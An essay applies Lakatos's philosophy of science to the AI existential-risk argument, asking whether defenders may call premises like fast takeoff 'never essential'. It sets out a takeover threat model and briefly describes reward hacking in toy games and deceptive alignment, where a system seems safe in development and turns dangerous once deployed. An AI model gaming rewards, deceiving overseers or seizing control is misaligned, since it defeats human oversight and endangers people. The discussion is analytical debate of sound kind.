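# Saying after the evidence that a premise was never essential: fast takeoff, utility functions and the hard core of the AI risk argument

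## The accusation and the argument it is aimed at

The AI existential risk argument concludes that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take the future out of human hands. Steve Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom gave it much of its form between about 2007 and 2014, before today's language models existed. AI has since developed in ways that few of the early texts describe, and people now disagree about which premises the argument needed. Some critics say that its defenders drop a premise when evidence goes against it and then claim it was never essential. Defenders tend to answer that the critics have mistaken an illustration, or one author's expectation, for a premise. Both sides sometimes cite the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who described how scientists protect some claims and give up others when a prediction fails.

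### The argument in five steps

Proponents have put the argument in many ways. The version below stays close to the one in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini in *Philosophy Compass*.

1. People build AI systems that match or exceed humans at the tasks that bring power, such as research, persuasion and making money.
2. These systems pursue goals, in the sense that they choose actions for the sake of where the actions lead.
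3. The goals differ from what people wanted, by enough to matter.
4. People do not find and correct the difference in time.
5. The systems gain control at human expense, and the loss is permanent, because people who have lost control cannot take it back.

None of this requires the system to be hostile. Proponents rely on the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, serve almost any final aim. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose only goal is to prove theorems. Money would help it do so by paying for research assistants and computing time.

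The claim that goals will come out wrong rests on how reinforcement learning works. Designers give a system a reward signal and adjust the system to earn more reward, rather than writing down how it should behave. One system that was rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to steer in circles collecting points, without trying to win. Another learned during training to collect shields, which helped against monsters, and kept collecting them in worlds that had no monsters. These toy cases show that a gap easily opens between what designers reward and what they want, but not whether the gap would be wide enough, in a powerful enough system, to cause a catastrophe.

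### Where utility functions and fast takeoff came in

The five steps mention neither utility functions nor fast takeoff. Older versions used both, at particular points.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that an observer can describe an agent's choices as seeking the highest expected number. It was used to support the claim that advanced systems will pursue goals at all. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, dates a turn from speculation towards decision theory to the 2000s. Omohundro and Yudkowsky drew on decision theory for what philosophers now call coherence arguments. Suppose that a system prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers. A trader can keep offering it these swaps and collect a penny every time. An expected utility maximiser cannot have such preferences.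 According to the argument, sufficiently advanced systems will not leave themselves open to this kind of exploitation, so they will behave as expected utility maximisers, which are a kind of goal-pursuing agent.

Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales have objected that the link between avoiding exploitation and maximising expected utility is looser than this. If they are right, the risk argument loses generality, because the coherence argument covered any sufficiently advanced system, whatever its design. A proponent who gives up the coherence argument can still reach the same step another way. Joseph Carlsmith argues that systems with goals are useful, so developers will either build them on purpose or get them as a by-product of training on hard tasks. (Eric Drexler disputes this, and thinks that people can have advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind.) Carlsmith's argument is a forecast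 about developers and training, and does not depend on a utility function, whether written into the system or inferred from its behaviour.

Fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI too quick for people to correct mistakes on the way. It came in at two points: as a reason to expect AI far more capable than people, and as a reason to think that nobody would have time to intervene. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) offers a simple model. The speed of improvement equals optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve):

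$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{D}{R}$$

Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, optimisation power D grows in proportion to capability I, say D = cI. If recalcitrance R stays constant, capability grows exponentially and doubles every (R ln 2)/c units of time. If R falls, capability grows faster.

The equation alone does not imply a fast takeoff in the sense that matters here, because the doubling time could be days or decades, depending on R and c. A doubling time of decades would leave people plenty of time to notice mistakes. Bales and colleagues similarly allow that it might take years of trial and error to turn a 10% gain in capability into a 10% gain in the ability to design AI.

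Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the whole argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They put rapid self-improvement in a separate argument, as one of several reasons to expect AI systems to become powerful. Two of the other reasons don't require a sudden jump. Software is easy to copy, so a very large number of capable systems might act together, and people might voluntarily hand over power, as an army might hand control of its drones to AI.

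A premise can be missing from the compressed wording and still be part of the reasoning. For example, in Cappelen and colleagues' scheme, one way humanity survives is that people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems, and the speed at which AI improves affects whether they can. Both texts also appeared after ChatGPT, so they cannot show what Bostrom or Yudkowsky believed a decade earlier.

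### Lakatos's misbehaving planet

Lakatos was arguing with Karl Popper, whose department in London he had joined. Popper held that honest scientists state in advance what result would make them give up a theory. Lakatos replied that every theory faces known counterexamples from the start, so dropping theories just because they were refuted would immediately end all science. He explained what scientists do instead with a story about an imaginary planet, which he told in his lectures and published in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968).

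Lakatos tells a story about an astronomer who calculates a planet's path from Newton's laws and then sees the planet stray from it. The astronomer keeps the laws and proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling the first one off course. A better telescope fails to find it, so he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it. A satellite fails to detect the cloud, so he blames the theory behind the satellite's instruments. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos's longer treatment from 1970, the astronomer supposes that a magnetic field disturbed the instruments, and another satellite finds no field. Either the astronomer then proposes another explanation, or everyone forgets the case.

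The logic is the same at each stage. Call Newton's laws C and everything else that goes into the prediction B. When the prediction fails, it follows only that C and B are not both true. The astronomer has to decide which to reject, and every time he replaces B and keeps C.

Lakatos called C the hard core, the claims that proponents decide not to give up when a prediction fails. B is the protective belt, the auxiliary assumptions that they change instead. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core and a plan for developing them. The straying planet is an anomaly, an observation that conflicts with what the programme as a whole led people to expect. A programme is progressive if each new version makes predictions that the previous one did not, and at least some of these come true. It is degenerating if its new versions only accommodate what has already happened, or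 if their new predictions keep failing.

In his 1968 version, Lakatos treats the case as an outstanding scientific success, provided that each guess adds something testable and some of the guesses prove right. In his 1970 version, nobody ever finds anything, and he uses the story to argue that even a theory as good as Newton's may forbid no observable event. The astronomer behaves the same way in both, so we can't judge whether the programme is healthy from his refusal to blame Newton alone. Lakatos's standard example of an unhealthy programme was Marxism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) quotes his complaint that Marxists predicted the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, saw it happen in Russia, and explained the failure with hypotheses "cooked up after the event".

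The astronomer, though, never says that the law of gravitation was never part of Newtonian physics. He changes the belt and leaves the boundary between belt and core where it was. Defenders of the AI risk argument are accused of moving that boundary through retrospective designation, which means stating, after an anomaly, which claims do or do not belong to the hard core.

### The accusation

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a blunt version of the charge against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared the same year. Faced with evidence that seems to challenge them, they write, the two have consistently argued that their theories "were always compatible with the new evidence". The evidence they have in mind is mainly that language models turned out to be friendly and fairly easy to steer. Barnett and colleagues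 run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say that its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the matter. They do not use Lakatos's terms. In those terms, and applied to a single premise, the charge becomes an argument:

1. Defenders of the AI risk argument used a certain claim as a premise.
2. Evidence went against the claim.
3. Only then did the defenders call the claim inessential.
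4. The proponents of a research programme must choose its hard core before the anomaly arrives.
5. So the defenders' move is illegitimate.

Steps 1 to 3 are historical, and dated texts can in principle settle most of them, though step 2 also requires judging what the evidence shows. Step 4 is philosophical. Between steps 4 and 5, critics make another philosophical assumption, which they rarely state, that breaking the rule spoils the defenders' reply even when their argument is sound without the claim.

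The historical steps are hard to establish. "Defenders" covers many people, and Barnett and colleagues themselves complain that no single text unifies the AI safety community. If Bostrom relied on fast takeoff in 2014 and someone else argues without it in 2025, there may be no one who changed position. "Used" is also vague, since an author can state an expectation alongside an argument that doesn't depend on it. A claim can also fail on one reading and hold on another, as may happen with any claim phrased in terms of utility functions.

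Barnett and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern they see. Either Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret their past claims, or the claims were always vague enough to fit any observation. They add that the result is the same, but the difference matters for the numbered argument. Evidence can't go against a claim that fits any observation, so a critic who says a claim was that vague gives up step 2. Vagueness is a real fault, and arguably a worse one, but critics have to choose which charge they are making about any given claim.

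Step 4 resembles Popper's rule, which Lakatos quotes, that scientists must lay down the criteria of refutation beforehand. But Popper's rule concerns which observations would count against a theory, while step 4 concerns which claims make up the core. Someone could follow either rule while breaking the other. If Lakatos did not impose step 4's requirement, critics have to defend it without his authority.

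### Three verdicts

The reply "that was never essential" is an accurate clarification if the defenders' earlier texts made the argument without the claim, or said the argument would hold without it. It is a legitimate repair if the claim was a premise and the defenders now have something else that supports the conclusion in its place and that other people can examine. It is an illegitimate rescue if the claim was a premise, nothing has replaced it, and the defenders remain as confident in their conclusion as before.

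Lakatos's earlier work on mathematics offers a respectable precedent for repairing an argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a counterexample sometimes refutes a premise of a proof but not the theorem, and the mathematician then looks for a new premise that supports the theorem as well as the old one did. But a defender who repairs an argument and insists that the change only clarifies it may have a good argument and a false account of its history. A critic can accept the argument and still reject that account.

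Yudkowsky and Soares, as Barnett and colleagues report, answer the objection that AI capabilities might increase slowly with a comparison between AI systems and dragons that people try to enslave. They say it hardly matters how quickly the dragons grow up, because once mature they will "look at each other and nod" and then roast their keepers. This reply is a clarification if the pair, or whichever earlier authors the critic has in mind, said before the evidence came in that slow growth would not save us. It is a repair if they once relied on speed and now have another reason why people would fail to correct the systems. One candidate is deceptive alignment, in which a system appears safe during development and turns dangerous on deployment, so extra time produces only false reassurance. The dragon comparison alone does not provide such a reason, because it assumes that the keepers learn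 nothing useful while the dragons are small.

Barnett and colleagues attack that assumption. They argue that AI systems will pass through a long middle stage in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and that developers can observe and fix problems during that stage, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If they are right, the replacement premise is false, and that would be a reason to reject the argument no matter when anyone first put the premise forward.

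A critic who first calls a claim essential after evidence has gone against it is also classifying it in retrospect, and needs an earlier text as support just as a defender does.

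## Does Lakatos require the core to be fixed in advance?

Critics can cite two pieces of Lakatos's wording to support the rule that proponents must choose their core before the anomaly arrives. He writes that proponents make the core "irrefutable" by a "methodological decision". In both the 1968 and the 1970 versions, he also says that a good series of theories grows out of a research programme "adumbrated at the start", meaning sketched in outline. Together, these suggest that proponents first outline the programme, then decide what to protect, and only then face the tests.

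Lakatos's account of how Newton worked fits this reading. On this account, Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, moving round a fixed sun. His own third law ruled that model out, because the planet must also pull the sun, so he let both move round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with balls, set the balls spinning, let the planets pull on one another, and allowed them to bulge. He made the early changes for theoretical reasons, without waiting for a prediction to fail. Lakatos believes Newton knew his first models were false and roughly what would replace them. If Newton had planned in such detail, he presumably also knew which laws he was building on.

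A practical argument also supports the strict reading. If proponents may redraw the boundary after every failure, they can place whatever failed outside the core. Everybody would then count as protecting their core, since the core would be whatever hadn't failed yet.

### What Lakatos leaves open

Neither wording settles the question. People can decide to protect a claim at any time, including when somebody first attacks it. Lakatos does describe the programme as sketched at the start, but he defines a programme as a set of rules about which lines of research to avoid and which to pursue. People can follow such rules for years without listing their core claims.

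The best evidence against the strict reading is a footnote from 1970, where Lakatos writes that the core of a programme does not emerge fully armed like Athene from the head of Zeus. It develops slowly, through "a long, preliminary process of trial and error", which he says he will not discuss. So, on his view, proponents don't need a finished core on the first day. But a defender of the strict reading can fairly stress the word "preliminary". If the trial and error comes before proponents start to protect the core, then Lakatos allows the core to form slowly but does not address whether they can redraw it later.

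In 1968 Lakatos went further, arguing that the premises behind a failed prediction never form a complete list. They end in an "etc." that covers everything nobody thought to write down, such as the assumption that no other body is interfering. After the failure, a scientist can take an assumption out of the "etc.", state it for the first time and reject it. Lakatos compares this to a target that takes shape while the arrow is already in the air. In his words, "Criticism does not assume a fully articulated deductive structure: it creates it." He also observes that physicists rarely state their theories fully enough for a critic to pin them down, so serious criticism has to begin by reconstructing the theory.

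A critic who sets out the AI risk argument from old texts as a numbered list, with fast takeoff among the premises, is doing what Lakatos recommends. A defender who replies that the list is wrong is taking part in the same work. But Lakatos is mainly concerned here with premises that nobody had stated, so his remark is a weaker defence of an author who stated a premise, relied on it, and withdrew it when it failed. He does say, though, that propositions keep being "added and deleted" as the structure develops.

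In 1970 Lakatos also says that a programme's core may crumble if the programme stops anticipating new facts. He contrasts this view with that of Henri Poincaré, the French mathematician who treated the basic principles of mechanics as conventions. In another passage from that year, Lakatos separates the core from the looser ideas that guide the work, such as the idea that planets are essentially spinning tops, roughly spherical and subject to gravity. Newtonians never held to this picture rigidly, since planets also have, for example, electromagnetic properties. So proponents can organise a great deal of work around an idea without putting it in the core. A critic who shows that proponents talked about a claim constantly has shown that it guided them, but still has to show that the conclusion depended on it.

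I think Lakatos doesn't require proponents to announce the core in advance, or even to have finished working it out. But his account does require that they treat some claims as protected when they respond to the anomaly, since otherwise there would be no distinction between the core and the belt they adjust. Whether they did so is a historical question that their earlier writings can help to answer.

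Lakatos liked to tell the history of an idea as it would have gone if everyone had reasoned well, and to put what really happened in the footnotes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he once defended a statement in his main text as "heuristically correct" although "historically false". "It was never essential" can be a statement of this kind. The AI risk argument may work without some claim, and its early proponents may still have relied on that claim. A defender who presents the tidied version as what people believed in 2008 leaves out the actual history, which Lakatos at least put in his footnotes.

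### Three ways to be ad hoc

If knowing when the core was fixed doesn't settle whether a defence is legitimate, we need another test. Lakatos mainly asks whether a change is ad hoc, a term he uses for three different faults. He numbers them, but descriptive names are easier to follow.

- A change is empty if the new theory predicts no new facts, so that it has no more content than its predecessor or its competitors.
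- A change is unconfirmed if the new theory does predict new facts, and none of these predictions comes true.
- A change is off-plan if the new theory predicts new facts, and some of them may even turn up, but the change has nothing to do with the programme's plan for developing its theories.

Lakatos needed the off-plan fault because his other definitions can count an unrelated addition as progress. Suppose someone adds a prediction about the price of herring to a theory of gravity, and the prediction comes true. The enlarged theory has more content than the old one, and some of the extra content has held up, so by those definitions it has made progress. Lakatos concluded that new assumptions must come from the programme's own plan. He thought much of the social psychology of his day had this fault. Drawing on the psychologist Paul Meehl, he suspected researchers of using statistical techniques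 to produce many small "novel" predictions with no unifying idea behind them.

Retrospective designation does not fit neatly under any of the three. "That claim was never in the core" is a statement about an argument, not directly about planets or AI systems, so we have to look at what happens to the theory itself. If none of the theory's implications depended on the dropped claim, the theory is the same as before, and there is no change to call ad hoc. Otherwise, dropping the claim leaves a theory that implies less, which makes the change empty. The change can't be unconfirmed, because it predicts nothing new, and the question of whether it is off-plan arises only when proponents replace the claim with something else.

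In 1968, Lakatos described the bad case more precisely. A theory's proponents can answer a counterexample with an explanation that increases the theory's content, or with a "linguistic reinterpretation" that decreases it and removes the contradiction by changing what the words mean. His example is the reaction of Descartes's followers to Newton. They held that things move only when other things push them, but Newton's gravity seemed to act across empty space. The Cartesians could remove the contradiction by reading "action at a distance" as shorthand for a hidden mechanism of pushes. Lakatos would have counted this as good science if someone had described the mechanism and derived new testable facts from it. In his judgement the Cartesians did not do this, and their reading of Newton only changed the wording. A forecaster who wrote "soon" and now explains that it always meant "eventually"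 is also removing a contradiction by changing what a word means.

Lakatos did allow some retreats that Popper would have forbidden. Lakatos would let a physicist say that all bodies obey Newton's laws except for seventeen anomalous ones, provided that the new version explains at least some earlier anomalies and that its proponents still regard the seventeen as real problems. It then hardly matters whether they call the seventeen exceptions or refutations.

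I think the most useful point in Lakatos for this dispute is that proponents may narrow their claims as long as they keep a list of what went wrong. When they inaccurately say in retrospect that a claim was never part of the theory, they remove an item from that list, because the claim's failure no longer counts as an anomaly that anyone has to explain.

Lakatos thought that the idea of a degenerating programme applied to any rational discussion, not only to physics, so his standards may apply to the AI risk argument even if it makes few predictions that anyone can check soon. He used the idea on a philosophical programme, Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of evidence. Carnap set out to show how facts could partly confirm scientific theories, but ended up, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the complaint, writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from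 an urn. Lakatos took it as a bad sign that Carnap was by then solving problems his own programme had created and had lost sight of the original one. The equivalent check for the AI risk argument is whether its revised versions still support the conclusion that AI could kill everyone or permanently take control from people. A defender who now claims only that AI could cause serious accidents is defending something much easier to believe.

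### A failed lemma and a surviving theorem

Lakatos's work on mathematics contains a more exact way of asking whether a premise was needed. *Proofs and Refutations*, which he published in 1963–64, is an imaginary classroom discussion of a formula for solid shapes. Take the number of corners V, subtract the number of edges E and add the number of faces F:

$$V - E + F = 2$$

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher presents a proof by the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy, which goes as follows for the cube.

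1. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat. The total is now 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw a diagonal across each of the five remaining faces. This adds five edges and five faces, so the total is 8 − 17 + 10, which is still 1.
3. Remove the resulting triangles one at a time, until only one is left. Each removal leaves the total unchanged.
4. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, which gives 1. So the total was 1 all along, and it was 2 before the first face came off.

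A student objects to the third step. Taking a triangle out of the middle of the network removes a face but no edges or corners, so the total falls by one. The step, or lemma, is therefore false as stated, but this doesn't refute the theorem, because the cube still has a total of 2.

The teacher responds by restricting the lemma to triangles on the boundary. A student points out that, in some orders of removal, taking away a boundary triangle can remove two edges and no corner, which raises the total by one. The teacher changes the lemma again, to say that there is some order in which the removals leave the total unchanged. This version claims less than the first, but it is enough for the proof.

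The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets this case beside two others. In the first, a counterexample refutes the theorem but none of the stated lemmas, which shows that the proof relied on an unnoticed assumption. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which the total is 4, can serve as an example. In the second, a counterexample refutes both the theorem and a lemma, as a picture frame does because of the hole through it. The mathematician can then make the lemma a condition of the theorem and claim the formula only for shapes without holes. This saves the theorem but excludes some shapes with holes that satisfy the formula. Taken to the extreme, the method yields the theorem that the formula holds for all shapes for which it holds.

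This suggests a test to distinguish a clarification from a repair or a rescue. The test is to write out the argument, find the step that uses the premise, and delete the premise. If the conclusion follows as well as before, the premise was unnecessary and the defender is only clarifying. Otherwise, the defender needs a replacement that supports the same step and that people can examine without already accepting the conclusion. "AI systems will be dangerous in some way or other" fails this requirement for the same reason as the theorem about all shapes that satisfy the formula.

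Lakatos did not make this a rule for the empirical sciences, although in 1970 he did describe Newtonians as diverting refutations to "hidden lemmas". The comparison with mathematics is also limited in an important way. When the lemma about triangles failed, anyone could confirm that the theorem still held for a cube by counting its corners, edges and faces, but no one can make a similar check on the claim that advanced AI could end human control. There is therefore no independent reason to expect that claim to survive the loss of a premise, and its support depends on the remaining premises and the replacement.

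The test also needs adjusting for arguments that make their conclusion likely without proving it. Suppose, for illustration, that a defender puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if takeoff is fast and 10% if it is not, and thinks a fast takeoff is 80% likely. Her overall estimate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If evidence then persuades her that a fast takeoff is only 20% likely, her estimate should fall to 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%, or 18%. She can truthfully say that fast takeoff was never essential, because some risk remains without it. But if she still says 42%, she needs a new reason. Much of the debate about what is "essential" would probably be more productive as a debate about how much such estimates should change.

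### Did Newtonians protect their core?

In Lakatos's main example, Newton's theory of gravity, the protected core consists of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. But astronomers proposed changes to the law of gravitation on at least two well-known occasions.

The first involved the moon. The point of its orbit farthest from the Earth, the apogee, itself travels round the Earth in a little under nine years. In November 1747 Alexis Clairaut told the Paris Academy of Sciences that Newton's law accounted for only about half of this motion. Leonhard Euler and Jean d'Alembert had run into the same shortfall. Clairaut proposed to add a term to the law, so that the force between two bodies at distance r would be proportional to

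$$\frac{1}{r^2} + \frac{k}{r^4}$$

where k is a small constant. The extra term shrinks so fast with distance that it could matter for the moon while making almost no difference to the planets. The naturalist Buffon objected that a fundamental law ought to have a single term. In May 1749 Clairaut withdrew the proposal. He had left out small quantities that he thought he could ignore, and when he carried the calculation further, Newton's original law gave nearly the whole motion.

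The problem was in the mathematics, and neither the law nor any assumption about the solar system had to change. This agrees with Lakatos's remark that a theoretical scientist's real difficulties come more from the mathematics of the programme than from anomalies. The case also supports being patient with a core, although the person who did the calculation had been ready to change the core for a year and a half.

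The other case is Mercury, whose perihelion (the point of its orbit nearest the sun) advances about 43 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory predicts. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might fall off with distance to a power slightly greater than 2. For a nearly circular orbit, a power of 2 + δ moves the perihelion forward by about 180° × δ per orbit. Hall's δ was 0.00000016, which gives about 0.104 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the roughly 415 orbits Mercury makes in a century.

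Simon Newcomb, who prepared the standard American tables of the planets, provisionally adopted Hall's figure. But the same law has to apply to the moon, which orbits Earth about 1,337 times a century, so the moon's closest point to Earth should move about 139 extra arcseconds over that time. Ernest Brown's detailed calculations of the moon's motion in the early 1900s ruled this out. In 1915, Einstein accounted for Mercury's 43 arcseconds with a new theory of gravity.

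In the terms used above, Hall's proposal was unconfirmed, because its new prediction, about the moon, was wrong. Its success with Mercury earned it little credit, since he had chosen the number to fit Mercury. Lakatos's original definition gave Einstein no credit for Mercury either, because a new fact had to be one that nobody knew, and astronomers had known about the anomaly for decades. His colleague Elie Zahar proposed counting a known fact as new if the programme's core had not been designed to explain it. Lakatos openly revised his theory to deal with this awkward case, accepting Zahar's proposal in a paper they wrote together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that some may find the amendment suspiciously ad hoc, but judges it an improvement.

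Alan Musgrave, who had edited conference volumes with Lakatos, objected in a 1976 essay that Newtonians had not decided to treat their core as irrefutable. Cases like these two support him, but someone who wants to keep the idea of a protected core could reply in a few ways.

One reply is that Clairaut and Hall stepped outside the Newtonian programme when they changed the law. This seems strained, since both kept the rest of Newton's physics, and Newcomb was not rejecting the programme when he put Hall's figure into his tables. Another reply is that the exact power of 2 was never in the core, which contained only an attraction that weakens with distance. But Lakatos put the law itself in the core, so anyone who says this after hearing about Clairaut is redefining the core retrospectively and would need an earlier text to support the claim.

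A better reply is that the protected core belongs to Lakatos's rational reconstruction of history. It describes what it would be reasonable for Newtonians to do, and a historian can note that some of them did otherwise. I think this works, but it means the "decision" is no longer a dated event, so critics can't fault proponents of the AI risk argument for lacking one.

Clairaut and Hall also each specified which part of the inverse-square law they wanted to change and by how much, which the accused defenders of the AI risk argument are said not to do. Neither claimed that the law had been only an illustration.

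### Cores that change, and admitting it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the American philosopher Larry Laudan agreed with Lakatos that at any given time a scientific tradition contains some claims that its members cannot reject without leaving it. But he held that these claims change over time. He argued that Newtonians in the eighteenth century regarded absolute space and time as part of the core, and that by the middle of the nineteenth century they no longer did.

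On Laudan's view, whether a claim is in the core depends on the date. A defender could truthfully say that fast takeoff is not part of the core of the AI risk argument now. Saying that it never was is a larger claim, covering every earlier date, and the current state of the argument is no evidence for it. Laudan's view is therefore more lenient than Lakatos's toward defenders who change their minds, but it does not support those who deny having done so.

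If members can replace a tradition's core piece by piece, the tradition might eventually keep its name and none of its original claims. Laudan answers that neighbouring stages share most of their assumptions. That explains why we call it one tradition, but it doesn't show that evidence for the early version supports the late one. A critic may still reasonably ask for the late version's argument from scratch.

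Even if proponents had broken a rule about the core, it isn't clear what would follow. Paul Feyerabend argued that if Lakatos's method requires scientists to abandon degenerating programmes, it will end some that would have recovered, and that if it doesn't, it is hardly different from "anything goes". Lakatos replied that his method was for appraising programmes, not for advising anyone what to work on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he left no worked-out answer beyond that. Musgrave, who co-wrote the entry, attempted one on his behalf in 1976, but the entry's 2026 revision still describes the problem as open.

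But Lakatos did ask people who stay with a struggling programme to admit its shortcomings, such as failed predictions. If they do, they may carry on. He never forbids a defender to drop a premise after the evidence has turned against it, so he doesn't give critics the rule they wanted. Critics can still demand, following Lakatos, that the defender admit dropping the premise and list it among the programme's failures.

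## Prout's hypothesis: a core restated after the anomalies and partly vindicated

Lakatos's main example, apart from Newton's, of a programme that outlived its anomalies is Prout's hypothesis about atomic weights. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, the first volume of his collected papers, he describes how the hypothesis survived a century of contrary measurements, and he calls the result a spectacular success. But the claim that scientists finally accepted differed from the one they had rejected, and Lakatos decided long afterwards what the programme's core had been.

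### Half a hydrogen atom

An element's atomic weight is the weight of its atoms compared with that of hydrogen atoms. In 1815 the physician William Prout claimed, in an anonymous paper, that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Carbon's is about 12, oxygen's 16 and sodium's 23. A year later he suggested that all the other elements might be made of hydrogen, in which case a carbon atom would be twelve hydrogen atoms stuck together.

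Chlorine did not fit because careful measurements kept giving an atomic weight of about 35.5, and no atom can contain half a hydrogen atom. Some chemists responded by making the unit smaller. Jean de Marignac in Switzerland proposed half a hydrogen atom, and Jean-Baptiste Dumas in France later allowed quarters. This removed the contradiction but made the claim much weaker, because more elements would match by chance. If atomic weights were random and a chemist counted anything within 0.1 of a multiple as a match, 20% of elements would match multiples of 1, 40% multiples of a half, and 80% multiples of a quarter.

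In 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas, whose measurements were the most precise of their time, concluded that Prout's theory was "without foundations". Marignac accepted Stas's experiments as exact but replied that nobody had ruled out a flaw in the methods themselves.

This reply was logically open to him. As Lakatos points out, Prout's claim concerns pure elements, so a weight of 35.5 contradicts it only if the chlorine in the flask is pure. Lakatos imagines a chemist who has put a gas through seventeen purifying procedures. The chemist can observe that he has carried out all seventeen, but his belief that whatever remains must be pure chlorine is a theory, which might be false. Lakatos would settle such a conflict by trying to replace the theory under test, then the theory behind the measurement, then perhaps both, and keeping whichever combination leads to the most new predictions that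 come true.

For the next fifty years nobody found a replacement that worked. In 1871 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell argued that there could not be two kinds of hydrogen, because chemists had a way to separate heavier molecules from lighter ones and had never separated hydrogen with it. In 1886 the English chemist William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were averages. He was right, but according to Lakatos the detailed theories he built on the idea were false and led to no new facts.

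Prout's supporters had some evidence, since many atomic weights lay close to whole numbers, though chlorine's did not. In 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt estimated that the probability of so many weights falling this close by chance was at most one in a thousand.

### Two kinds of chlorine

The answer came from research on radioactivity. Ernest Rutherford, Frederick Soddy and others kept finding substances that differed in their radioactivity but that no chemical process could separate. In 1913 Soddy called such substances isotopes, forms of one element that behave alike chemically but differ in atomic weight.

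If isotopes exist, an element's atomic weight can depend on where a sample comes from. Lead provided a test because it forms from both uranium and thorium. Uranium atoms weigh about 238 and throw out eight particles of weight 4 as they decay into lead. Thorium atoms weigh about 232 and throw out six.

$$238 - 8 \times 4 = 206 \qquad\qquad 232 - 6 \times 4 = 208$$

Ordinary lead has an atomic weight of about 207.2, so lead from uranium ores should be lighter than ordinary lead and lead from thorium ores heavier. In 1914 Theodore Richards at Harvard and several other chemists found that lead from uranium ores was lighter, and Soddy found a heavier lead in a thorium ore.

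Chlorine's turn came in 1919, when Francis Aston in Cambridge built the mass spectrograph. This instrument sends electrically charged atoms through electric and magnetic fields, which bend the paths of light atoms more than those of heavy ones, so that atoms of different weight hit a photographic plate in different places. Chlorine left marks at about 35 and 37, and none at 35.5. By modern measurements, about 75.8% of chlorine atoms weigh 34.97 and the other 24.2% weigh 36.97. Their average is

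$$0.758 \times 34.97 + 0.242 \times 36.97 = 26.507 + 8.947 = 35.454$$

Chlorine from almost any source contains nearly the same proportions of isotopes, so careful chemists kept agreeing on an atomic weight that no single chlorine atom has. Soddy compared their work to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

Chlorine's average atomic weight alone would be poor evidence for isotopes. Mixing 35 and 37 in the right proportions gives any number in between, so a chemist who proposed two kinds of chlorine in 1860 would have been choosing the proportions to fit the anomaly. Better evidence came from Aston, who found the two weights separately, and from Soddy and others, who predicted the direction of the difference in lead's atomic weight before anyone had measured it.

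### What was left of Prout's claim

Scientists kept the idea that all atoms consist of a few common building blocks but dropped the claim that every element's measured weight is a whole number. They also changed what "pure element" meant. Stas considered a sample pure if chemists could not separate it any further, but after Soddy, chemically pure chlorine could still be a mixture of isotopes, and the whole-number claim applied to each isotope.

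The building block changed as well. Around 1920 physicists thought that atomic nuclei contained electrons and hydrogen nuclei, which Rutherford named protons partly with Prout in mind. On that view the lighter chlorine isotope contained 35 hydrogen nuclei, which is close to what Prout had suggested. After James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, physicists came to describe the same nucleus as 17 protons and 18 neutrons, so Prout's hypothesis looked less accurate in 1935 than it had in 1925.

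Even the isotopes do not weigh whole multiples of hydrogen. Modern tables use a twelfth of the mass of a carbon-12 atom as their unit, and a hydrogen atom weighs about 1.008 units.

| | Weight in modern units | Weight in hydrogen atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter chlorine isotope | 34.97 | 34.7 |
| Heavier chlorine isotope | 36.97 | 36.7 |
| Ordinary chlorine | 35.45 | 35.2 |

Measured in hydrogen atoms, as Prout proposed, ordinary chlorine comes closer to a whole number than either of its isotopes does. The nineteenth-century figure of 35.5 came from a scale on which oxygen weighs 16, but oxygen weighs about 15.9 hydrogen atoms. The isotopes fall short of whole numbers because a nucleus weighs less than its separate parts. The 17 protons, 17 electrons and 18 neutrons of the lighter chlorine atom would weigh about 35.29 atomic mass units apart, but they weigh 34.97 together because they lose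 energy, and therefore mass, when they combine. Carbon loses a similar share of its mass, so measuring in twelfths of a carbon-12 atom brings most isotopes close to whole numbers.

### Why Lakatos approved of the change

Lakatos says that the new meaning of "pure element" stretched the concept and changed the research programme. He calls this step "revolutionary" and "highly creative". Like the Cartesians who reread Newton's gravity, Soddy removed a contradiction by changing the meaning of a word. But his new meaning also let chemists predict that lead from different ores would have different atomic weights, and measurements confirmed this.

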